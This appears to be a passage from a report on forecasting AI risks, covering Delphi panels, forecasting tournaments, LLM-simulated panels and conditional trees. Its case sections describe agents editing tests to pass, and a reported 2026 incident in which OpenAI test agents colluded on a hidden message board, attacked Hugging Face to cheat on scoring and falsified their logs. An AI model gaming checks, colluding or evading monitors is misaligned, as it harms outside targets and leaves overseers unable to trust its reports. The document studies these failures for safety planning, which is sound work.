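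$$18 \times 0.10 + 6 \times 0.05 = 2.1$$

or more of the 24 risks reaching the catastrophic level by September 2030. If none does, that will count against the panel, but it is hard to say how much. If the 24 outcomes were independent, the chance of none would be about 11% at most. If catastrophes nearly always came together, it could be as high as 78.5%. The panel never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe, which is probably the number a government would most like to have.

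The panel may also have overestimated the risks because it judged each one separately. When Tetlock's experts judged possible futures for Canada this way, their probabilities added up to far more than 100%, which exposed the mistake. A total above 100% wouldn't reveal a mistake here, because several catastrophes can happen and the categories overlap (an AI that helps make a bioweapon belongs in at least two). An evaluator could learn more from the lower levels, because harms of $1 million or $100 million are common enough to show within a few years whether the panel ranked the risks in roughly the right order.

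Vulnerability is partly factual, so an evaluator could compare the ratings with later losses in each industry. Such losses can't settle who is responsible, because that depends mostly on values. If a bank's customers lose their savings to AI fraud, the loss doesn't show whether the model's developer or the bank should have prevented it.

### A panel that looks for disagreement

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller panel on European AI policy, held in 2024. It used a Policy Delphi, a version of the method that tries to bring out disagreement instead of reducing it and is meant for questions with no single correct answer. The researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Of these, 29 took part, with 22 responding in the first round and 19 in the second. They rated how likely and how desirable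 various developments were, such as the EU setting up citizen panels on AI, and explained their answers.

In the second round, the organisers asked new questions about specific policies. They didn't share detailed results from the first round, and they let new people join, so respondents had no group median to move towards. The panel thought that policies it wanted, such as more citizen participation, were less likely to happen. It also largely agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on how well authorities enforce them than on their technical details or scope.

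Coverage, applied to arguments instead of harms, is a fairer test of this panel than accuracy or convergence. An evaluator can check whether a conventional Delphi's final median was closer to the truth than its first, but that test makes no sense for the question of whether Europe *should* have citizen panels. Convergence isn't a success here either, since a position that disappears between rounds may be the one a minister most needed to hear. To measure coverage, someone who hadn't seen the panel's answers could list the main arguments for and against the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's 2025 proposal to loosen some of its digital rules, and then count how many of them the panel had raised a year earlier. An ordinary public consultation from the same period could serve as the comparison.

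The panel probably missed some of the arguments from business, because only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second. Ojanen and colleagues expected a Policy Delphi to suit AI better than a Delphi that seeks consensus, but they didn't run both, so the study doesn't test this. The panel's likelihood ratings can be checked against later events, but only after someone decides what probability "likely" stands for.

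### A tournament about the end of the world

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resembled a Delphi panel but also scored its participants. Over four months, 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists and some were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to Hadshar, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons, and the tournament had four stages. Participants first worked alone, then in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, and later in teams that mixed the two groups.

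The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups argued for months, with money at stake, but the gap hardly narrowed. Delphi is supposed to work because people who know less move towards the views of those who know more. Here, each group could reasonably believe that it was better informed, the specialists about AI and the superforecasters about forecasting.

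The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. This time the participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

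In an invented example, a participant who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance considers whether an AI will evade a laboratory's attempts to shut it down by 2030. She thinks this is 40% likely. If it happens she would move to 29%, and if it doesn't she would move to 14%, which is consistent because $0.4 \times 29 + 0.6 \times 14 = 20$. The change she expects, in one direction or the other, is

$$0.4 \times 9 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.2$$

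percentage points, so this is a good crux for her. It may do little to bring her closer to a sceptic, though. If the same event made the sceptic's 0.12% ten times higher, he would still be at only 1.2%. But cruxes at least give two people who disagree about 2100 something they can check in 2030.

### The questions that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Institute scored the forecasts on those questions and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* For four questions about AI, the table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome.

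| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. All four outcomes resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would make the specialists' combined probability about 65 times as high as the superforecasters', but that calculation is valid only if the outcomes were independent.

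The specialists' more accurate forecasts about AI may not show much insight into AI, since specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were less accurate. Specialists forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50. It cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. One possible explanation for the results in both fields is that people who work on a technology expect a lot from it, so they look perceptive when it advances quickly.

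Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much better than individual forecasts but still didn't beat extending the trend. The superforecasters may have had trouble with AI because they tend to expect little change, which works well on most questions but badly on a technology that is speeding up.

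People's accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship to their views on the risks by 2100. The specialists' better forecasts of test scores therefore don't show that their 3% estimate is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%. More of the tournament's forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

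### Asking the same people again

The Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same kinds of people every month for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes a typical round from the summer of 2025, which had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy researchers. LEAP doesn't seek agreement among its members, but it frequently asks questions with short deadlines, so people can check the answers much sooner than 2030.

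*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert in Wave 2 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems with a prize of $1 million each. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, on the equations that describe how fluids flow. If that counts as a yes, a 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.32, but it would have got the same score if the solution had come in 2039. A question with a single deadline therefore can't show that the experts were probably wrong about the timing by many years.

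LEAP also shows how hard it is to write questions about outcomes that nobody can measure. In one early question, panellists predicted how the panel would later describe the speed of AI progress. The Institute at first reported their answers as the chance of progress at each speed. But someone who is sure that progress will be moderate, and expects 30% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 30% while thinking there is almost no chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out the error, and the Institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

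Later rounds covered AI's role in AI research, among other subjects. In February 2026 the Institute published superforecasters' views on when AI would beat ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Institute's blog post made them sound more bullish than the full report did. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July the Institute had announced that AI was probably level with skilled human forecasters on the test. In June the panel also revisited one of its first questions, on AI's impact on society by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* calls this the first time that LEAP had gathered updates to an earlier question. Repeating questions can show whether experts change their minds when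 the evidence changes.

### When everyone is wrong in the same direction

Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, included its forecasts in his comparison of predictions with events. The public and the superforecasters missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly over-optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

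| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench Pro), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
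| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Researchers in the field did no better on mathematics. More than 1,000 of them were surveyed in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd had given it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

He blames his errors partly on not knowing whether a recent speed-up in progress would last, which often led him to forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects a score of 2% to gain two points a year will predict 12% after five years, but if the score doubles every year, it will reach 64%.

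Some forecasts did not fit the pattern. Most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The median forecasts of test scores in the survey that Epoch AI analysed were also mostly close, except on hacking. Todd chose which forecasts to review. He also covered a period in which progress sped up, and the company leaders might have come last in a slower one.

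Even so, when everyone errs in the same direction, consensus becomes much less valuable. Averaging many forecasts works because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, and it does nothing about a mistake they all make. Suppose $n$ people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is $\rho$, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Their average is then only as good as that of

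$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

people whose errors are unrelated. If $\rho$ were 0.3, a panel of 272 would be worth about 3.3 independent people, and a panel of five would be worth 2.3. Recruiting the other 267 would add the equivalent of one person. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI risk experts, but like the scientists on Cooke's panels, they probably share many assumptions.

Mixing groups helps if the groups make different mistakes. On the tournament's four AI questions, a compromise between specialists and superforecasters would have been less accurate than the specialists' forecasts alone. Adding company leaders might have improved the average, since they erred in the opposite direction. But they had products to sell, so an organiser in 2025 would have had good reason to distrust them.

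Nearly all the scored questions are about what AI can do or earn, so they provide little evidence on whether the experts underestimated the dangers too. Faster progress might also bring better defences, so the members of the Delphi panel could underestimate AI progress and still be too pessimistic about harm.

### Replacing the panel with language models

A three-round Delphi study with people usually takes three or four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) propose running the whole procedure with language models. The organiser writes a question and a packet of evidence, and gives copies of a model different roles, such as a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer. The copies go through the usual Delphi rounds, giving reasons for their estimates, while another copy mediates. The organiser then averages the final answers.

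The method is for estimating quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as the chance that a given attacker would break into a hospital. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested it first on a quantity they could observe: how often various AI agents succeed at three sets of hacking and security tasks. They hid one result, showed the panel the others, and asked for the missing figure. With two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results.

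This is good evidence that the models can fill a gap in a table, but weaker evidence for Delphi. The panellists answered only once, so the test can't show whether feedback between rounds helps. Most of the accuracy also came from knowing the agents' names. When the researchers hid both the names and the task descriptions, the correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on one set and below zero on the other two. On one set, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is the case that matters most for anticipating new dangers.

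Lorenz and Fritz also used panels of AI models to repeat three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how much AI would help someone create malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5.0 points of the first human panel and Claude's within 12.8. Because the human panels disagreed so much, agreement with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy. In a study of rising sea levels, both model panels' estimates of the ice sheets' contribution by 2050 under high warming were about half the human median.

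The simulated panellists' roles made little difference to their estimates. In a study of ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, different roles on the same model gave first-round estimates 2.4 points apart, while the same role on different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. After the mediator's feedback, these gaps narrowed to 0.5 and 4.4 points, so five "experts" on one model gave nearly the same answer while most of the disagreement between models remained. Lorenz and Fritz advise treating the first-round spread, or the difference between models, as the better sign of uncertainty.

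One question in that study shows how a shared error arises. The panellists were told that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but in each model's panel, four of the five panellists started by multiplying the two numbers to get $165,000. A human malware analyst and a human compliance officer might well have read the evidence differently because of their different training, but here the same model played both roles. The researchers found the problem by reading the panellists' reasoning. When they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human median.

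Larger panels of models don't automatically fix this. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a forecasting competition in which a team of the ten best AI forecasters finished almost level with ten professionals, 0.26 points behind per question. A team of all 274 AI forecasters finished 12.08 points behind. The weaker members may have lowered the average, but their errors didn't cancel out.

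The questions in that competition also had answers that eventually became known. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now matches or beats the best people on such questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to unusual ones, such as what would follow *if* some event happened. Most quantities in a risk model are conditional in this way. A panel of AI models is easy to rerun, however. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer measurements to the evidence on sea levels, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11 to 28%. An organiser could just as easily run a panel hundreds of times with and without feedback. This would give Delphi the control condition that human panels have nearly always lacked, though the result would hold only for models.

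## Which features of these methods carry over to failures of advanced AI?

Most of the evidence so far concerns sales figures, elections, test scores and hazards with a long history. The failures of advanced AI that people worry about most have little history, so methods that work on those subjects may not work on these failures. Three past AI failures offer a partial check. Researchers had described all three in general terms beforehand, and in the most recent case a company's own staff had seen the problem weeks before it turned into an attack on another firm. The most useful features are therefore probably those that help turn a general warning into an early test whose result someone must act on.

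### What counts as foreseen

In hindsight it is easy to find warnings that seem to match a failure, so it helps to set a standard before looking. Here a warning counts only if it appeared before the first widely reported harm. It *names* the failure if it describes the kind of system and the kind of harm. It *specifies* the failure if it also explains how the harm comes about and in what setting. It is *testable* if a developer could have used it to design an experiment.

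This search gives a generous estimate of coverage, because it matches each failure that occurred against anything anyone wrote, whereas a safety team would have had only one workshop's list. It cannot measure precision, because it leaves out warnings about things that never happened.

### Exploiting flaws in an objective

Developers train an AI system by rewarding some measurable result, and the system may learn to get the reward without doing what they wanted. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of this in 1960 by argument alone, writing that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. He also liked to illustrate the danger with fiction, including "The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

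In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues called this problem reward hacking and gave examples that an engineer could test. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, might switch off its own camera. Later that year, researchers at OpenAI reported a real case from a boat-racing game. Their program never finished the race, because it scored more by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly.

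Language models now cheat in ordinary programming work. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes the typical case in early 2026, in which a single agent edited the tests that its code had to pass or opened an answer file it was not supposed to see.

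Wiener had identified this failure by 1960, and by 2016 researchers had specified it and made it testable. Developers still haven't solved the problem, even though few warnings are better than this one.

### Dependence on companion chatbots

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was startled by how readily people confided in it. His secretary, who knew how simple it was, asked him to leave the room while she used it. In a 1976 book he warned that even brief use of such a program could cause delusional thinking in ordinary people. The film *Her* (2013) showed a lonely man falling in love with an AI assistant. In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind listed the risk that people who think of a chatbot as human will rely on it too much or tell it things they should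 keep private.

In the best-known case of harm, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot character. His mother sued the company that ran it. Her lawsuit made the danger widely known, but it can't show how common such harm is.

The earlier warnings described the failure, and Weizenbaum had seen people's attachment firsthand. But the warnings included little about who would be most at risk or how much use would be harmful. A developer could have studied this before launch by giving volunteers a chatbot for a month. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the best-known trial of this kind only in March 2025. About 1,000 people took part for four weeks, and the heaviest users reported more loneliness and dependence. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, though, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

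### Agents that worked together

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and had set each one up to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the tests so they could cheat. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read much of the record, so some details may be wrong.

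Seventeen months earlier, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had warned that groups of agents might collude and develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single agent had. They criticized developers for testing AI systems in isolation and recommended testing whether groups would collude or override safeguards. In January, the theoretical paper *Institutional AI* (2026) argued that agents will collude whenever it serves their goals, whatever their safety training. A second 2026 paper with the same main title studied collusion between language models in simulated markets. In May, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defined collusion as agents coordinating to get around safety limits that apply to each one individually, and said tests of single agents cannot predict it.

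These researchers had named the failure and described roughly how to test for it, but they hadn't anticipated the setting. Hammond and colleagues expected collusion in competitive settings such as markets, where people don't want agents to cooperate. OpenAI's agents were working on separate tasks rather than competing. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that about a third of these tasks were accidentally impossible, which gave many agents a reason to look for help with cheating.

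The argument from incentives was also partly wrong. Cotra, one of the investigators, found that agents often risked failing their own task to get information for the group. If agents colluded only when each one gained by it, we would expect some to leave the risky work to others.

Cotra lists five things she misjudged after the attack became public but before she saw the evidence: the number of agents, the amount of messaging, the agents' goals, their willingness to make sacrifices, and their attempts to falsify their own logs. If a specialist got all of this wrong even after learning of the attack, a workshop would have had little chance of getting it right beforehand.

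The most specific warnings came from inside OpenAI. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. Another team had seen an agent using the board about a month earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) adds that OpenAI shut the messaging down in early July, but agents soon found another way to leave messages.

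| Failure | Earlier warnings | Where they came from | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in an objective | 1960 and 2016 | Theory, then experiment | Very little |
| Dependence on companion chatbots | 1976, 2013 and 2021 | Watching users, fiction, a list of risks | Who is most at risk, and after how much use |
| Agents that worked together | February 2025 to May 2026 | Theory and simulations | The setting, the scale and the agents' goals |
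| The same failure, seen inside OpenAI | May and June 2026 | Staff and monitoring software | How far it would go |

None of these warnings came from a Delphi panel, a scenario exercise or a design workshop. This is only weak evidence against those methods, because researchers publish their theories and experiments, while companies rarely publish what their workshops find. The last row is more worrying because staff had already seen the problem, so a better list of risks would not have helped them.

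### What is different about advanced AI

Forecasters do well to start from a base rate, but the available rates at which AI agents act against real targets during tests differ by a factor of nearly 4,000. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies, a rate of about 0.002%. The UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The models, tasks and definitions differed, so both rates may be correct, and a forecaster has to choose between them.

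Better incident records would help forecasters. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. METR had already documented dozens across the major companies. If those companies all used the same definitions and reported how many runs they had checked, forecasters would have a usable incident rate within months.

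Unlike a bridge or a pump, an AI system can also respond to being tested. The agents in July had read a published paper about their test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's scoring software would check how they got their answers, so they looked for ways to falsify their logs. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A clean log from an AI system is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than one from a machine that cannot edit its own record.

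Rare behaviour matters more when there are many agents. If each agent independently has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, a test of 100 agents has about a 1% chance of showing the behaviour, while a run with 30,000 has about a 95% chance. One board may be enough if other agents then join it. A developer could therefore test agents one by one, find nothing, and still be very likely to see a board in a large run.

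Finally, AI changes faster than most panels work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows by nearly 80% during a three-month Delphi study. The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of that year.

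People can also often produce AI failures on a small scale, quickly and cheaply, which isn't possible with most dangerous technologies. A developer can run the same agent 1,000 times in a closed network and change one condition at a time, whereas a nuclear engineer can't repeat a meltdown that way. Developers can also learn from old runs. Anthropic published its review of 141,006 runs nine days after OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible for the attack. This advantage is smaller for companion chatbots, because dependence develops over months and the trial itself may hurt participants.

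### Feature by feature

A safety team can use individual features of a method without adopting all of it. The table lists seven features and the condition each needs to work.

| Feature | Evidence so far | What it needs | Does advanced AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers before discussion | Averages of private estimates are hard to beat | People who make different mistakes | Partly, since many experts share assumptions |
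| Exchange of reasons | Mixed, but mostly from students with little to exchange | Someone who knows more and is free to share it | Partly, since much of the knowledge is inside companies |
| Prompts for neglected categories | People seldom notice what a list leaves out | An up-to-date list of categories | Yes, for categories that someone has already thought of |
| Varied participants | Promising, but without control groups | People with different knowledge, and attention to minority views | Yes, if developers let outsiders in |
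| Conditional probabilities | Logically sound, but barely tested on scenarios | Consistent estimates and a plausible link between events | Partly, since the later event may have no precedent |
| Dated indicators | They make early checks possible, with no proven gain in accuracy | A clear event, and someone who must respond to it | Yes for small failures, rarely for catastrophes |
| Scored feedback | Weighting experts by test questions improved panels | Many similar questions with quick answers | Yes for abilities and small failures, no for catastrophes |

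Independent answers are worth keeping even though AI experts share many assumptions, because they cost almost nothing and protect the one person who disagrees. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks and have similar incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Their work is a RAND review of forecasts about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers checked it.)

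Exchanging reasons could be more valuable for AI than it was in the almanac experiments, because people know different things about AI. In June 2026, for example, a few people at OpenAI knew about the message board, and an outside panel on agent safety would have learned a lot from any one of them. But employees usually can't share such information. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies track how much of their AI research is automated and record it in a standard format, so that they could later share the data securely with regulators. This might work for other indicators too, though the researchers acknowledge that no company wants to go first.

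Prompts probably help most when a team has overlooked a whole category of risk. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification of AI risks, has a category for risks from interacting agents, divided into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A team that had thought only about single agents would notice the gap on reading this heading. But a checklist can only spread what some people already know, because someone has to add a heading before it can prompt anyone. Teams should list risks freely before they see the checklist, so that it doesn't limit what they think of.

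The usefulness of dated indicators depends on how people respond when one appears. Sarma and colleagues advise against having indicators automatically set off a response. They point out that policy did not change dramatically when AI passed several thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and that people find it hard to specify thresholds in advance and disagree about what crossing one means. This is a good argument about national policy, but it is less convincing for a single experiment, where the event is easy to define and a mistaken stop delays work by a few days. OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide under pressure whether a message board was serious enough to stop an evaluation, when they could have followed a rule written beforehand.

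Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, are more favourable to thresholds. They propose defining risk thresholds with measurable indicators, and suggest that rival companies might want to share them. They also want researchers to update forecasts about AI's effects as field tests and usage data come in. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, but they commented on a committee's draft instead of first answering privately. The document also aims to present points of broad agreement, so an unusual warning could easily have been dropped. It lists research priorities and provides no evidence that forecasters who follow them do better.

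Forecasters need short deadlines if their scores are to help them predict failures of current AI systems. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments about milestones 6 to 24 months away. The shorter end of that range seems much better, because a score that arrives after two years is about systems that nobody uses any more. If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI can complete would triple in six months and grow about 100-fold in 24. Sarma and colleagues also caution that good calibration on clear, short-term questions may not carry over to vague, long-term ones, so a good score on small failures is only a weak reason to trust a forecaster about a catastrophe.

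### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a diagram for choosing which early questions to ask when a team doesn't have time to ask them all. It starts from a distant question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. An expert then names a crux, an earlier event that would change their answer. The tree branches into a future where the event happens and one where it doesn't, and the expert can name a further event on each branch.

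The method ranks these cruxes by how much each is expected to change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives some later disaster a 10% chance. (The numbers are invented.) One possible early event would raise that to 60%, but has only a 1% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, the forecast falls only to about 9.5%. Another has a 50% chance of happening, and would move the forecast to 14% if it happens and 6% if it doesn't. The expected changes, in percentage points, are

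$$0.01 \times 50 + 0.99 \times 0.5 \approx 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$$

The less dramatic question is four times as informative, because its answer will be useful either way.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied the method to AI risk in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of the risk of extinction. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). The interview questions also covered different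 subjects, with about 20% concerning concrete harms from AI, compared with 7% of the websites' questions.

This comparison was easy to win because people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them, not ones that shed light on extinction. The measure also depends entirely on how eight people said their views would change, and nobody can check before 2030 whether they were right. Even the highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored only 6.34% of the maximum. Still, the method addresses a real problem, since a team could otherwise spend months on forecasts that wouldn't change any decision.

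One question from the structured interviews, produced by 2023, was whether developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI by 2050, at a cost of more than $5 million, after power-seeking behaviour such as hacking or infiltrating important systems. This fairly specific description came close to the events of 2026, though the deadline now looks far too late. In August 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI said that it had quarantined a model and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Whether these events match the question depends on whether a quarantine counts as disabling the model, whether the agents were seeking power, and what the response cost.

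The specialists considered extinction more likely if such a warning came. A reader of the forum summary of *Conditional Trees* objected that a warning might instead lower the risk by making governments and companies take the danger seriously. The two views are compatible, because learning that an AI has attacked someone is a reason to think AI is more dangerous than it seemed, even if the response to the attack makes everyone safer. A conditional probability describes what a forecaster should believe after an event, not what the event causes. A company choosing what to do needs an estimate of how a particular action would change the risk, and Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts should address such choices more often.

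The main practical drawback is the work involved. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to the figure Sarma and colleagues cite, so it would have grown about fivefold over those 17 months. At the current pace, it would grow about 26-fold in the same time. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview and using language models or paid volunteers to speed up the work. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) offers an easy way to reuse the results, with a public page where anyone can forecast the extinction question and four of the most informative earlier ones.

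### From an open list to a dated test

A company could combine these features into one procedure and complete it in about a month. Nobody has tested the whole combination. The example is about coordination among agents, and all its numbers are invented.

The organiser recruits six people: two engineers who run tests, a security specialist, a fraud investigator, a biologist who studies animal cooperation, and a researcher from another organisation. The organiser tells them that agents in separate tests have cheated together, and each person spends 15 minutes alone writing down how the agents might have done it. The organiser then shows them the ten headings that Hammond and colleagues use, such as collusion and selection pressures, and asks for at least one new entry under each. The group collects 40 entries. Nobody estimates probabilities that day, because explaining a failure tends to make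 it seem more likely.

One entry reads "agents leave messages for each other in a place that several tests share". The next day, the organiser turns it into a dated question by asking whether agents in any group will exchange information that helps them cheat during a trial of 300 groups of 50 agents, ending on 15 March. The six answer privately with 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 70%, for a median of 15%. They then exchange written reasons. The engineer who said 70% has noticed odd file names in last month's logs. After a second private round, the answers are 10%, 20%, 35%, 45%, 50% and 75%, for a median of 40%. The organiser keeps both sets of answers.

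The group also gives an 8% chance that the company's agents will attack an outside organisation within a year. Its members would raise this to 14% if the trial finds cheating and lower it to 4% if it doesn't. The trial has a 40% chance of finding cheating, so the expected change is 4.8 percentage points. Another candidate, the next model's score on a hacking test, would change the forecast by only about one point, so the group chooses the trial.

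The trial takes place in a closed network. The engineers deliberately make some tasks impossible, since these seem to have set off the cheating in July, and leave a harmless shared folder where agents could write messages. A separate system that the agents can't reach records everything they do. If this kind of cheating happens independently in 1% of groups, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one case among the 300 groups, because $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$. Finding no cases would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below about 1%, provided the recording works and the agents don't behave better because they recognise a test. It would be weaker evidence about a run in which thousands of agents share one network.

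Before the trial starts, the company puts a rule in writing. If the recorder catches even one such exchange, the person on call stops every similar evaluation, and only a named senior manager who didn't design those evaluations can restart them. The rule also applies to messages that staff notice outside the trial. It is probably the step that would have mattered most in 2026, because OpenAI's staff had seen the message board without any trial.

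On 15 March the organiser scores everyone's final estimate. If the agents did cheat, the engineer who said 75% gets a Brier score of 0.125 and the person who said 10% gets 1.62. One result is too little to show who forecasts well, but the company needs to repeat the trial with each major new model anyway. After a few rounds with several questions each, it can start giving more weight to the people who have done best.
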